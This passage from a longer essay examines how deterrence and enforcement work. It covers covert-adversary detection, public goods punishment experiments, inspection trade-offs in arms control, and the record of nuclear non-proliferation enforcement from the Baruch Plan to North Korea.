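The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call someone in this position a covert adversary, meaning that he is willing to cheat but not to get caught. They give a protocol a "deterrence factor" ε if the chance of catching him is at least ε times the chance that he cheats. Suppose he gains G if he gets away with it and loses L if someone catches him, and let q be the chance of detection. He holds back if qL ≥ (1 − q)G, which is the same as

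q ≥ G/(G + L).

If an attacker would gain as much from success as he would lose if caught, a detection chance of one half is enough to deter him. Larger plots are usually easier to detect. If, for example, each participant has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving the plot away, the chance of detection is about 10 per cent for a plot of five people and 64 per cent for one of 50. It passes one half at 35 people. The penalty should therefore deter anyone planning an attack that needs hundreds of helpers, unless the gain is much larger than the penalty.

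In this example, the chance of detection rises with the number of participants, not the number of victims, and cheap technology can let a few people kill many. If one person can make a pathogen alone, the chance of detection stays at 2 per cent however many people the pathogen would kill, and the penalty would have to be 49 times the gain to deter him. The attacker's dilemma therefore protects best against the large organisations needed to build a nuclear weapon, and worst against "small kills all". Like any form of deterrence, it also fails against someone whom no penalty would deter.

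### The enforcer as a player

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing institutions, thought economists took enforcement too much for granted. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007), distinguishes the legal game, which contains only permitted moves, from the true game, which also contains illegal ones. A law may give everyone a good reason to prefer one permitted move to another and still fail, because people gain more from bribery or theft than from either. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones.

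Hurwicz's title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that husbands could trust the guards they set over their wives. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz offers several ways out. Some enforcement needs no guards, such as a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, are honest by conviction and have enough power to restrain the rest. Ambition can have the same effect, as in his example of senior officials who exposed a bribery ring partly because it advanced their careers. Voters can dismiss the supervisors of corrupt police, even though the police have power over the voters. Finally, three guards can stand in a circle, each watching the next.

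These arrangements show that the chain can end, but each relies on something that a strong enforcer might remove. Hurwicz assumes free voting, but a police force that has captured the state can cancel elections. His circle works only if being watched keeps the guards honest, and the three guards in his example could simply split the treasure.

The economist Barry Weingast is known for observing that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that markets need a limited government, whose institutions credibly commit it to respecting economic and political rights. He attributes much of the success of limited government in England and the United States to federalism, which divides power between levels of government. Greif (2025), in *Commitment, Coercion, and Markets*, distinguishes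 institutions that enforce contracts from those that constrain coercion by keeping people with force from abusing others' property rights. Without the second kind, people may not bring their goods to market even if the courts work well. Aldashev and Zanarone (2014), in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, similarly find, in a formal model of a ruler who promises both to enforce contracts and to respect property, that better enforcement may fail to increase productive exchange if the ruler can expropriate a high share.

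A calculation shows why good pay can prevent ordinary corruption but not a seizure of power. Suppose that honest service pays an enforcer 10 a period and that his discount factor d is 0.9. Serving honestly forever is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If he would lose his job from the next period on for taking a bribe, the bribe has to be more than 90 to tempt him. But if he can seize power for good and collect 20 a period, doing so is worth 200, and his pay no longer restrains him. Patience doesn't help either, because a higher d raises the value of honest service and of seizing power in the same proportion.

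Making capture reversible does help. If the citizens have an 11 per cent chance of removing him in each later period, and he gets nothing after that, capture is worth 20/(1 − 0.9 × 0.89), or about 100. A modest but lasting chance of removal thus does as much as doubling his pay. A 50 per cent chance that the attempt fails at the start and leaves him with nothing would have about the same effect. An enforcer's incentives get much worse once nobody can undo what he has done, and this result doesn't depend on the numbers used here, which are all invented.

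### A hired outsider in medieval Genoa

Greif's *Building a State* applies this reasoning to Genoa, which for 150 years hired an enforcer who never seized power. Around 1100, two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had most of the city's military force. They shared power under elected consuls and kept the peace by mutual deterrence. In Greif's model, overseas trading privileges made the city richer but also made control of it more valuable, so clans relying on deterrence had reason to avoid acquiring too many privileges.

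The threat from Emperor Frederick Barbarossa helped keep Genoa's clans united. When it receded in 1164, civil war broke out, and fighting resumed from 1189 to 1194. The Genoese then began to hire a podestà, a foreigner who brought his own soldiers and governed the city as judge, administrator and military leader, usually for one year.

The podestà had to be too weak to conquer the city but strong enough to decide a fight between the clans. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has 4. Alone he can't beat either clan. If one clan attacks, he and the defenders together have 14 against 10, so neither clan wants to start a fight. His weakness also makes him hard to bribe, because a clan that won with his help could then refuse to pay him, and he couldn't force it to.

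The city took other precautions. It paid the podestà generously and had him chosen by a council whose members came from different districts, so that no clan controlled the choice. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property or do business there. When his term ended, he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct. Greif finds no podestà who tried to take over the city.

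Genoa is an exception to the rule that an enforcer must be stronger than everyone else. But the system worked only while the clans were roughly equal. If one clan had a strength of 20, the podestà and the other clan together could not have stopped it. The clans also stayed armed and still had reasons to fight, and Greif concludes that the system undermined political order in the long run. It would be even less effective against someone who could destroy a clan before the podestà arrived.

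### Rising rivals and preventive war

States can't easily hire an outside enforcer like the podestà, and they have trouble holding each other to promises. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful bargain should always leave both better off than fighting would. A bargain can still fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side would later have a reason to break its word and nobody could stop it. The political scientist James Fearon made this idea central to the study of war.

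Consider two states that dispute a territory yielding 10 a year, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of d = 0.9. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would keep the territory. The state stronger today would win 70 per cent of the time, so war is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival. Both would prefer dividing the territory's value 70 to 30 over fighting.

But suppose that by next year the rival will have a 70 per cent chance of winning. It will then reject any division that gives it less than 60. By waiting, the declining state can get at most the whole 10 this year and 40 from next year on, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 today. War now is worth 60, so the declining state attacks. The rival would gladly promise to accept 30 forever, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

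Patience makes war more likely here, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it helps sustain cooperation. A patient state gives more weight to the future period in which it will be weak. With d = 0.5, the same state would wait, because war would be worth 4 to it and waiting 18. This result depends on the shift in power being large, quick and impossible to prevent by agreement. If the rival's growing strength comes from a weapons programme, the two states could agree to stop the programme instead of fighting, but they would then need verification, a way of checking that each side keeps to the agreement.

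### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control because inspections also reveal things that would help in an attack, such as the layout of a military base or the weakness of its defences. Arms races are expensive, and most of them produce little that the same states couldn't have settled by negotiation. The usual explanation for why states race anyway is fear of secret cheating, but with good enough inspections neither side would have to trust the other.

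In their model, one state may secretly build up arms, and the other can reward it for not doing so or respond with war or an arms race. A deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the inspecting state is likely enough to detect cheating that the other state is better off complying. The security requirement is that the inspecting state doesn't learn so much that it would rather use the information than keep the deal.

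The requirements can clash, as the territorial dispute illustrates. Suppose the rival's weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 30 per cent chance of success each year. Success would raise the value of war to the rival from 20 to 60, so a year of cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 40 − 1 = 9.8. If the cheating is discovered, the rival loses up to 20 in benefits from peace, worth 18 today. The deal therefore holds only if cheating is discovered at least 54 per cent of the time. A successful programme reveals itself, so inspectors must detect at least 35 per cent of the work that hasn't succeeded yet. For a more skilled rival with a 50 per cent chance of success, they must detect 89 per cent.

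If inspections also help the inspecting state plan an attack, a deal can fail even if they would catch every violation. With the less skilled rival, it fails once inspections raise the inspecting state's chance of winning from 70 to about 80 per cent. At that point, the inspecting state does better by attacking than by accepting any terms that would keep the rival from expelling the inspectors and arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only violations, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

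They find the trade-off in three very different settings. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the cases are a selection and rest on what officials said they feared. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and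 foreign policy, is more hopeful. It finds that arms control is possible even in tense times if agreements balance transparency against secrecy.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. That makes the transparency requirement harder to meet, because spies and satellites have trouble telling a forbidden programme from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Making the material takes a few large, slow plants. Inspectors would have to see far more to verify the ban on turning it into weapons, because that is a small job that could be done at any of many military bases and pass for tests of ordinary explosives. Their model leaves out false alarms, though a vaccine laboratory could easily cause one.

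Small biology laboratories would also need very intrusive inspections, but the security requirement may be easier to meet there than at an army base. In a country with a free press and privately owned laboratories, inspectors would learn trade secrets that firms want to protect, but little that would help another state attack.

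## Experiments on punishment, authority and first strikes

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, people punish only when they benefit from it. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave that way, because participants play for money under rules the experimenters control. Most of these experiments use the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group.

In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays every player 0.4 tokens, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor. A free rider is someone who contributes little or nothing and still collects from the project.

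| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | None | 20 |
| **One player** | 8 | 28 |
| **Three players** | 24 | 44 |
| **All four** | 32 | None |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything. Yet *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports that players in twelve earlier experiments began by contributing about half of what they had. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

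The decline shows how weak community enforcement is when a group can't exclude anyone. A player angry at a free rider can respond only by contributing less, which hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider and gives them a reason to stop contributing.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what everyone had contributed and could assign punishment points to each other. Each point reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. The punisher paid from one token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten.

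Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing and earns 44. If each of the others spends one token to assign him a point, he loses 30 per cent and ends up with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. But each punisher would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others, so if all the players were selfish, none would punish and free riding would remain profitable.

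In the experiment, 112 students each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some, the "partners", stayed in the same group of four throughout each set of ten rounds. The rest, the "strangers", changed groups every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Strangers, final round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
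| **Partners, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Partners, final round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players punished even when they could gain nothing from it later, and most harshly punished the people who had contributed least. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the rest of the group received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of his earnings. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, since free riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators. Economists call this altruistic punishment because the punisher pays for it and others benefit.

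Anger makes a threat believable even when a calculating person would not carry it out. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had been punished. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* found that people kept contributing even when nobody would learn about the punishments until the end of the session, and that the fear of punishment was about as effective as seeing it happen.

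These results come from a setting that favours punishers. Fehr and Gächter hid who had punished whom and shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on screen, so players couldn't target their punishers for revenge. *Punishment*, a review of the research, notes that most experiments in which punishment accompanies more cooperation rule out retaliation. It also cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies that found signs of publication bias, so studies in which punishment worked may have been more likely to be published.

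Punishment in these games also differs from shunning because a player takes another's tokens without consent. Every player has the same power to do this, so the games resemble a society of armed individuals more than employers refusing to hire a cheat. Players can use this power against those who cooperate, too.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a punisher could pay one token to take away three from another player. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as free riders.

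The next table gives the averages for nine of the cities.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Chengdu** | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Istanbul** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Riyadh** | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

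Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most antisocial punishment, and being able to punish did not increase cooperation there. Punishment clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. When punishment was not allowed, students in Muscat contributed more than those in Boston, so the gap between the two cities when it was allowed comes from how people used punishment and how others responded to it.

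Antisocial punishment also seems to do more harm than ordinary punishment does good. When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups, each extra point of punishment aimed at people who contributed less than the punisher was associated with average contributions about half a token higher. Each extra point aimed at people who contributed as much as the punisher or more was associated with average contributions 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower.

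Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. In seven cities, players who had received more punishment in one round did significantly more antisocial punishing in the next. They couldn't tell who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Other players may have wanted to finish ahead of everyone else, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

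Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law is weak and surveys find more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that good courts and informal punishment strengthen each other. If so, punishment by peers is a poor substitute for a working state, because people punish cooperators more heavily where the state is weak.

That conclusion rests on a comparison of 16 groups of students, and *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that such comparisons are only correlational. Antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation rather than result from it, or some other feature of these societies might explain both.

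### Whether punishment is worth its cost

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer. In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, while each punishment point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. A punishment point therefore has to raise contributions by almost seven tokens to make up for the loss.

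The effect of punishment on welfare depends heavily on the setting. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of a public goods game at once, including group size, number of rounds, the cost of punishing and whether players could talk. Their 7,100 online participants played under 360 sets of conditions, half with punishment and half without.

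In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But it lowered earnings from 71 to 63 per cent, on a scale where 0 is what players earn when nobody contributes and 100 is what they earn when everybody does. A second wave, which repeated each set of conditions 8 to 12 times, found a smaller fall in earnings, from 72 to 68 per cent, which could just barely be due to chance.

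The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment cut that measure of earnings from 72 to 40 per cent under one set of conditions and raised it from 63 to 81 per cent under another. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how well punishment worked, and communication also changed the effect of other features, such as the length of the game. So an experiment with a single set of rules is weak evidence about punishment in general, even if it is large and careful.

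Punishment may work better over time, because a group that has learned to cooperate rarely needs to punish. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe an experiment with fixed groups and 50 rounds in which punishment raised both cooperation and earnings. They add that the rules restricted how players could punish, which could matter a lot if freer rules would have led to feuds.

### Moving to the group with sanctions

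People might prefer to live without punishment if it often makes them poorer. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 people in groups of 12, who chose between two sets of rules at the start of each of 30 rounds. Both sets let players contribute to the project, and one also let them pay one token to give another player a token or take three away.

At first, only 37 per cent of participants chose the rules with sanctions, and they earned less than the others in the early rounds. By the last round, 93 per cent were playing under those rules. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who played without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

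Those numbers come from only seven groups. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The results met all of their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose sanctions in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, those who chose sanctions earned only slightly more than those who did not, and the difference could be due to chance.

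This is good evidence that people will accept sanctions voluntarily once they see the results, at least in Europe. The pandemic forced Lo Iacono and colleagues to drop laboratories in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. The results from Athens and Muscat give reason not to assume the same outcome everywhere. The players could also reward each other, so punishment may not explain the whole effect.

The two communities in this experiment couldn't hurt each other. A free rider who stayed under the old rules took nothing from those who had left, and anyone who disliked the sanctions could move back in the next round. With dangerous biology, outsiders could harm the members of an agreement, so the members would have a reason to force its rules on them. People would then first lose the freedom to leave, which made the sanctions in this experiment voluntary.

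### Paying for a police force in advance

Peer punishment needs no preparation, but a police force costs money even in a year without crime. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between peer punishment and pool punishment, in which players pay a tax to a "police" before they know whether anyone will cheat. Eight of the 20 groups of five had both kinds of punishment available in the main game.

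In each round, a player could stay out and take a safe €0.40, or join the project and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the result equally among those who had joined. If all five contributed, each made a net €1.05. The police tax was another €0.50, and every free rider paid a fine of €1 for each taxpayer. Punishing someone individually also cost €0.50 and took €1 from that person.

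From round 11, the police also fined people who contributed to the project but didn't pay the tax. Individual punishers likewise had to punish contributors who did not punish. Use of the police then rose sharply. In the last ten rounds, most members of a group paid for the police 87.5 per cent of the time on average, and individual punishment almost disappeared. Free riding decreased, but average earnings fell by about a third once the wider fines began.

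The payoffs explain why the players kept such an expensive arrangement. If everyone contributes and pays the tax, each earns €0.55. A player who stops paying the tax saves €0.50 but owes €4 in fines, because the other four still pay it. Staying out altogether earns him only €0.40. No player gains by leaving on his own, even though all five would earn nearly twice as much if they abolished the police together and kept contributing.

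Cooperation is worth €0.65 more per round than staying out, and the police took €0.50 of that. Traulsen and colleagues see a parallel with Hobbes, whose central authority exists to prevent the worst outcome rather than to bring about the best one. The experiment also shows how an enforcer that punishes people for refusing to support it can become hard to remove, even if it does nothing wrong.

The size of the loss is less informative, because Traulsen and colleagues made the police expensive to see whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one. A real force could be much cheaper relative to the harm it prevents. It could also be much worse, because the police in this game were an automatic rule, with no officials who could take bribes or raise the tax for their own benefit.

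### Who gets the power

Groups can also leave punishment to one member. In an experiment reported in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), some group members paid less than others to punish. Without discussing it, groups tended to leave punishment to the strongest member, who paid the least and often punished even at a net loss. Central authority could therefore begin with differences in strength, before anyone agrees to create it.

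Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer their power to punish to someone else. Peer punishment alone failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation. Players who cooperated but didn't like punishing gave their power to those who were willing to use it for the group. The experiment is about as close as a laboratory has come to Hobbes's covenant, though the players gave up far less, only a few tokens' worth of power for the length of a session.

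Such consent depends on having enough cooperative people. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people into groups by how cooperative they were. Each group played under an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments, modelled on features that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources well. When the rules were fixed and the punishments high, even the uncooperative groups generally obeyed and contributed a lot. When the groups could vote on the rules, the uncooperative ones failed to build an institution that worked.

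This finding is awkward for dual-use technology, because the people most likely to agree to a strong enforcer are those who would keep the rules anyway, and an enforcer may have to be forced on those who most need it. But the experimenters who imposed the rules had nothing to gain from them, whereas a state that imposes rules on its rivals usually does.

Elections don't guarantee a fair-minded authority either. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski 2016), groups had ten rounds to raise a target sum together, and in one version elected representatives made the contributions. Voters favoured representatives who used extortion, which in game theory means pressing others to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. Such a representative may benefit his own voters at the expense of everyone else.

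An enforcer can also take bribes. Suppose an official must punish free riders in the four-player game from the start of this section. If he lets one player keep everything while the other three contribute, that player gains 12 tokens and the others lose 24 between them. If the free rider pays him a bribe of six tokens, both end up six tokens better off. The deal is voluntary, but like the sale of DNA to a murderer, it harms people who had no part in it.

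Muthukrishna, Francois, Pourahmadi and Henrich (2017) studied such deals in a game where a randomly chosen leader could punish players and take their bribes. Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* explains the underlying idea that corruption is a form of small-scale cooperation that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. When bribery was possible, giving leaders more power to punish lowered contributions to the public good, although more power usually raises contributions in games with honest punishers.

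Measures against corruption, such as making leaders' behaviour public, worked under some conditions. Where leaders were weak and the public good brought little return, these measures reduced contributions further, possibly because people who can see their leader taking bribes but can't do anything about it learn that contributing is foolish. Publishing an enforcer's actions is therefore unlikely to be enough unless somebody can act on the information. Players who had grown up in more corrupt societies accepted more bribes.

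### From lost tokens to catastrophe

The losses in all these experiments are small. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned $34 on average for about two hours, and nobody could lose more than part of that. How much we can learn about mass harm from such games depends on which of their features a real danger would share.

Most of these games make violations easy to see. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, every player immediately saw on a screen exactly what the others had contributed. With dual-use technology, it is hard to tell whether a laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon. The games therefore test how people behave when verification is good, and they probably overstate what punishment achieves when it isn't.

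The experiments also let people learn from mistakes. In nearly all the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, low contributors who had been punished gave more in the next round. Similarly, a fine can get a DNA supplier that skips some of its screening to change its behaviour before anyone gets hurt. After a successful attack with a pathogen, there may be no later chance to improve. The immediate jump in contributions in Fehr and Gächter's sessions is better evidence for such cases, because it shows that deterrence worked before anyone had been punished.

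Even then, a rate of cooperation that is excellent in the laboratory can be far too low elsewhere. In the final round with punishment, 33 of Fehr and Gächter's 40 partners contributed everything. The other seven hardly mattered, because the project's value depended on the total. If each of the 40 had been able to start a pandemic, and full contribution had meant not starting one, seven failures would have been a disaster. Prison is a stronger threat than losing a few tokens, but none of these experiments needed to include someone who couldn't be deterred, and their samples of students were far too small to be likely to include the one person in a million whom Bostrom worries about.

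*Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) includes a game closer in structure to a catastrophe. The group's outcome depends on its lowest contribution, much as one careless supplier can undo the screening of all the others. Fatas and Mateu ran the experiment in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment tends to be common. In the ordinary public goods game, antisocial punishment again damaged cooperation. When the lowest contribution determined the group's outcome, players punished much less, and sanctions substantially raised both contributions and earnings.

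That is encouraging for rules aimed at carelessness, because a negligent supplier loses along with everyone else in a catastrophe and so has a reason to respond when others punish it. The game does not include a player with the opposite interest, such as someone who wants a pandemic.

Herrmann and colleagues' results offer a little evidence about malice. Many of their anonymous participants paid to hurt people who had done them no wrong and had made them richer, so willingness to harm others at a small cost to oneself is evidently not confined to a few disturbed individuals. But the harm was three tokens at a time, often in revenge, and the people punished still went home with money, so we can't estimate from these results how many of the same students would kill.

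Fear could be a more common motive than malice, and it depends strongly on the size of the loss. Imagine two players who each hold something they value at V. Either can pay 1 to strike, which destroys everything the other has, including the ability to strike back. If both try, chance decides who gets there first. A player who thinks the other will strike with probability p can expect V × (1 − p) from waiting and (V − 1) × (1 − p/2) from striking. Striking is better when

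p > 2/(V + 1).

A player should strike only if he puts the chance of an attack above 18 per cent when V = 10, or above 0.2 per cent when V = 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains how people who stay peaceful over a few tokens might still attack each other when their survival is at stake, as in Jervis's doubly dangerous world. Conscience has the opposite effect, since people who would take a stranger's tokens may refuse to take his life. Laboratory games can't measure how strong that restraint would be, because testing it would be unethical.

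## The record of enforcing weapons bans by sanctions and strikes

Since 1946, governments have used inspections, sanctions, sabotage and bombing to try to stop each other from acquiring nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The stakes are far higher than in a laboratory game played for tokens, and the evidence is harder to interpret because there are few cases and nobody can rerun one without the sanctions or bombs.

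### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The United States made the first proposal for international control of atomic weapons while it still had the world's only atomic bombs. In March 1946 a group of officials and scientists led by David Lilienthal suggested that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Their plan relied on early warning rather than punishment. If a state seized the plants on its soil, the others would see it and have time to respond.

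Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. Under the ordinary rules, each permanent member of the UN Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto the Council's decisions and so block any punishment of itself. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

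The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would destroy their bombs first and work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay. Both sides faced a commitment problem. Under the American plan, Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its programme in return for an American promise. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have had to disarm before it could check on anyone else. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

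Dropping the demand about the veto probably wouldn't have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme ten months before Baruch presented it. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier proposal, thought the talk of certain punishment only gave the Russians a reason to refuse. Punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules.

### Three inspections or seven

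The next big dispute was about verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, which also gave them a chance to spy. He describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept.

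Suppose a country has 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections give a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven give 14 per cent. By the rule for covert adversaries, the penalty needed to deter cheating would be about 16 times the gain with three inspections and about six times with seven. If better seismographs cut the number of ambiguous tremors to ten, three inspections would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the test, so better instruments could have been worth more than the four extra visits.

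The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but not underground tests. That fits Coe and Vaynman's finding that most Cold War agreements covered things each side could monitor on its own.

### A treaty with inspectors and no police

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main rule against the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers, whose lasting privileges many other members resent. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

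The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states that promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check these declarations using seals, cameras and samples. This works well for declared sites but poorly for secret ones. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement from 1997, gives inspectors wider access.

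If inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-nation board can declare the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force in the UN's name, and any permanent member can veto either. A state may also leave the treaty on three months' notice.

### Iraq: a strike, a secret programme and a disarmament nobody believed

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections when it bought the Osirak research reactor from France. The IAEA had reported no breach. Israel's government nevertheless believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium, and in June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed it before it had started up. The raid killed eleven people. Israel acted on its own authority, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

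Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also pushed Iraq on to a slower and harder technical path. Ten years later Iraq was almost able to make a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre throughout the 1980s, but they saw only what Iraq declared, and the weapons work went on elsewhere.

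Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is consistent with Braut-Hegghammer's account, since the strike could have delayed Iraq's programme by years and also made Iraq want the weapon more. Nobody can know how far the programme would have got if the reactor had been left standing with French technicians working in it.

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, and heavy sanctions would stay in place until the inspectors were satisfied. Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were filming a convoy of enrichment equipment, and Iraq hid its biological programme until 1995. But American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and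 concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

Defeat, sanctions and intrusive inspection together disarmed Iraq but did not reassure other governments. The death toll from the sanctions is disputed. A 1999 survey implied that they had contributed to about half a million extra deaths of young children. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that the Iraqi government rigged that survey, citing later surveys that found no such rise in child mortality. The sanctions did impoverish the population, who had no say in Saddam's weapons.

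### Libya gave up its programme and North Korea kept going

Libya, also a member of the NPT, secretly bought a bomb design and centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. Muammar Gaddafi's government opened secret talks in March 2003. In October Western authorities diverted a ship with centrifuge parts aboard to an Italian port, and in December Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons. American and British teams and international inspectors removed or secured the nuclear equipment within months, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions.

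The talks with Libya began in the month the United States invaded Iraq, so fear may have played a part. Jentleson and Whytock (2005), in *Who "Won" Libya?*, give more weight to years of sanctions and diplomacy, and to an assurance that Washington wanted a change of policy, not of regime. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of coercion, had argued in the 1960s that a threat to punish works only if the target also believes that complying will spare it.

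In 2011 civil war broke out in Libya, and NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians. Before rebels killed him in October, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless. Libya was so far from a bomb in 2003 that keeping the programme might not have saved him. But the next leader who receives such an offer will know that Gaddafi gave up his programme and was later killed.

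North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors first analysed samples there in 1992, they found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It answered their request for a special inspection by announcing that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul. Instead, it made a deal with North Korea in 1994 that froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

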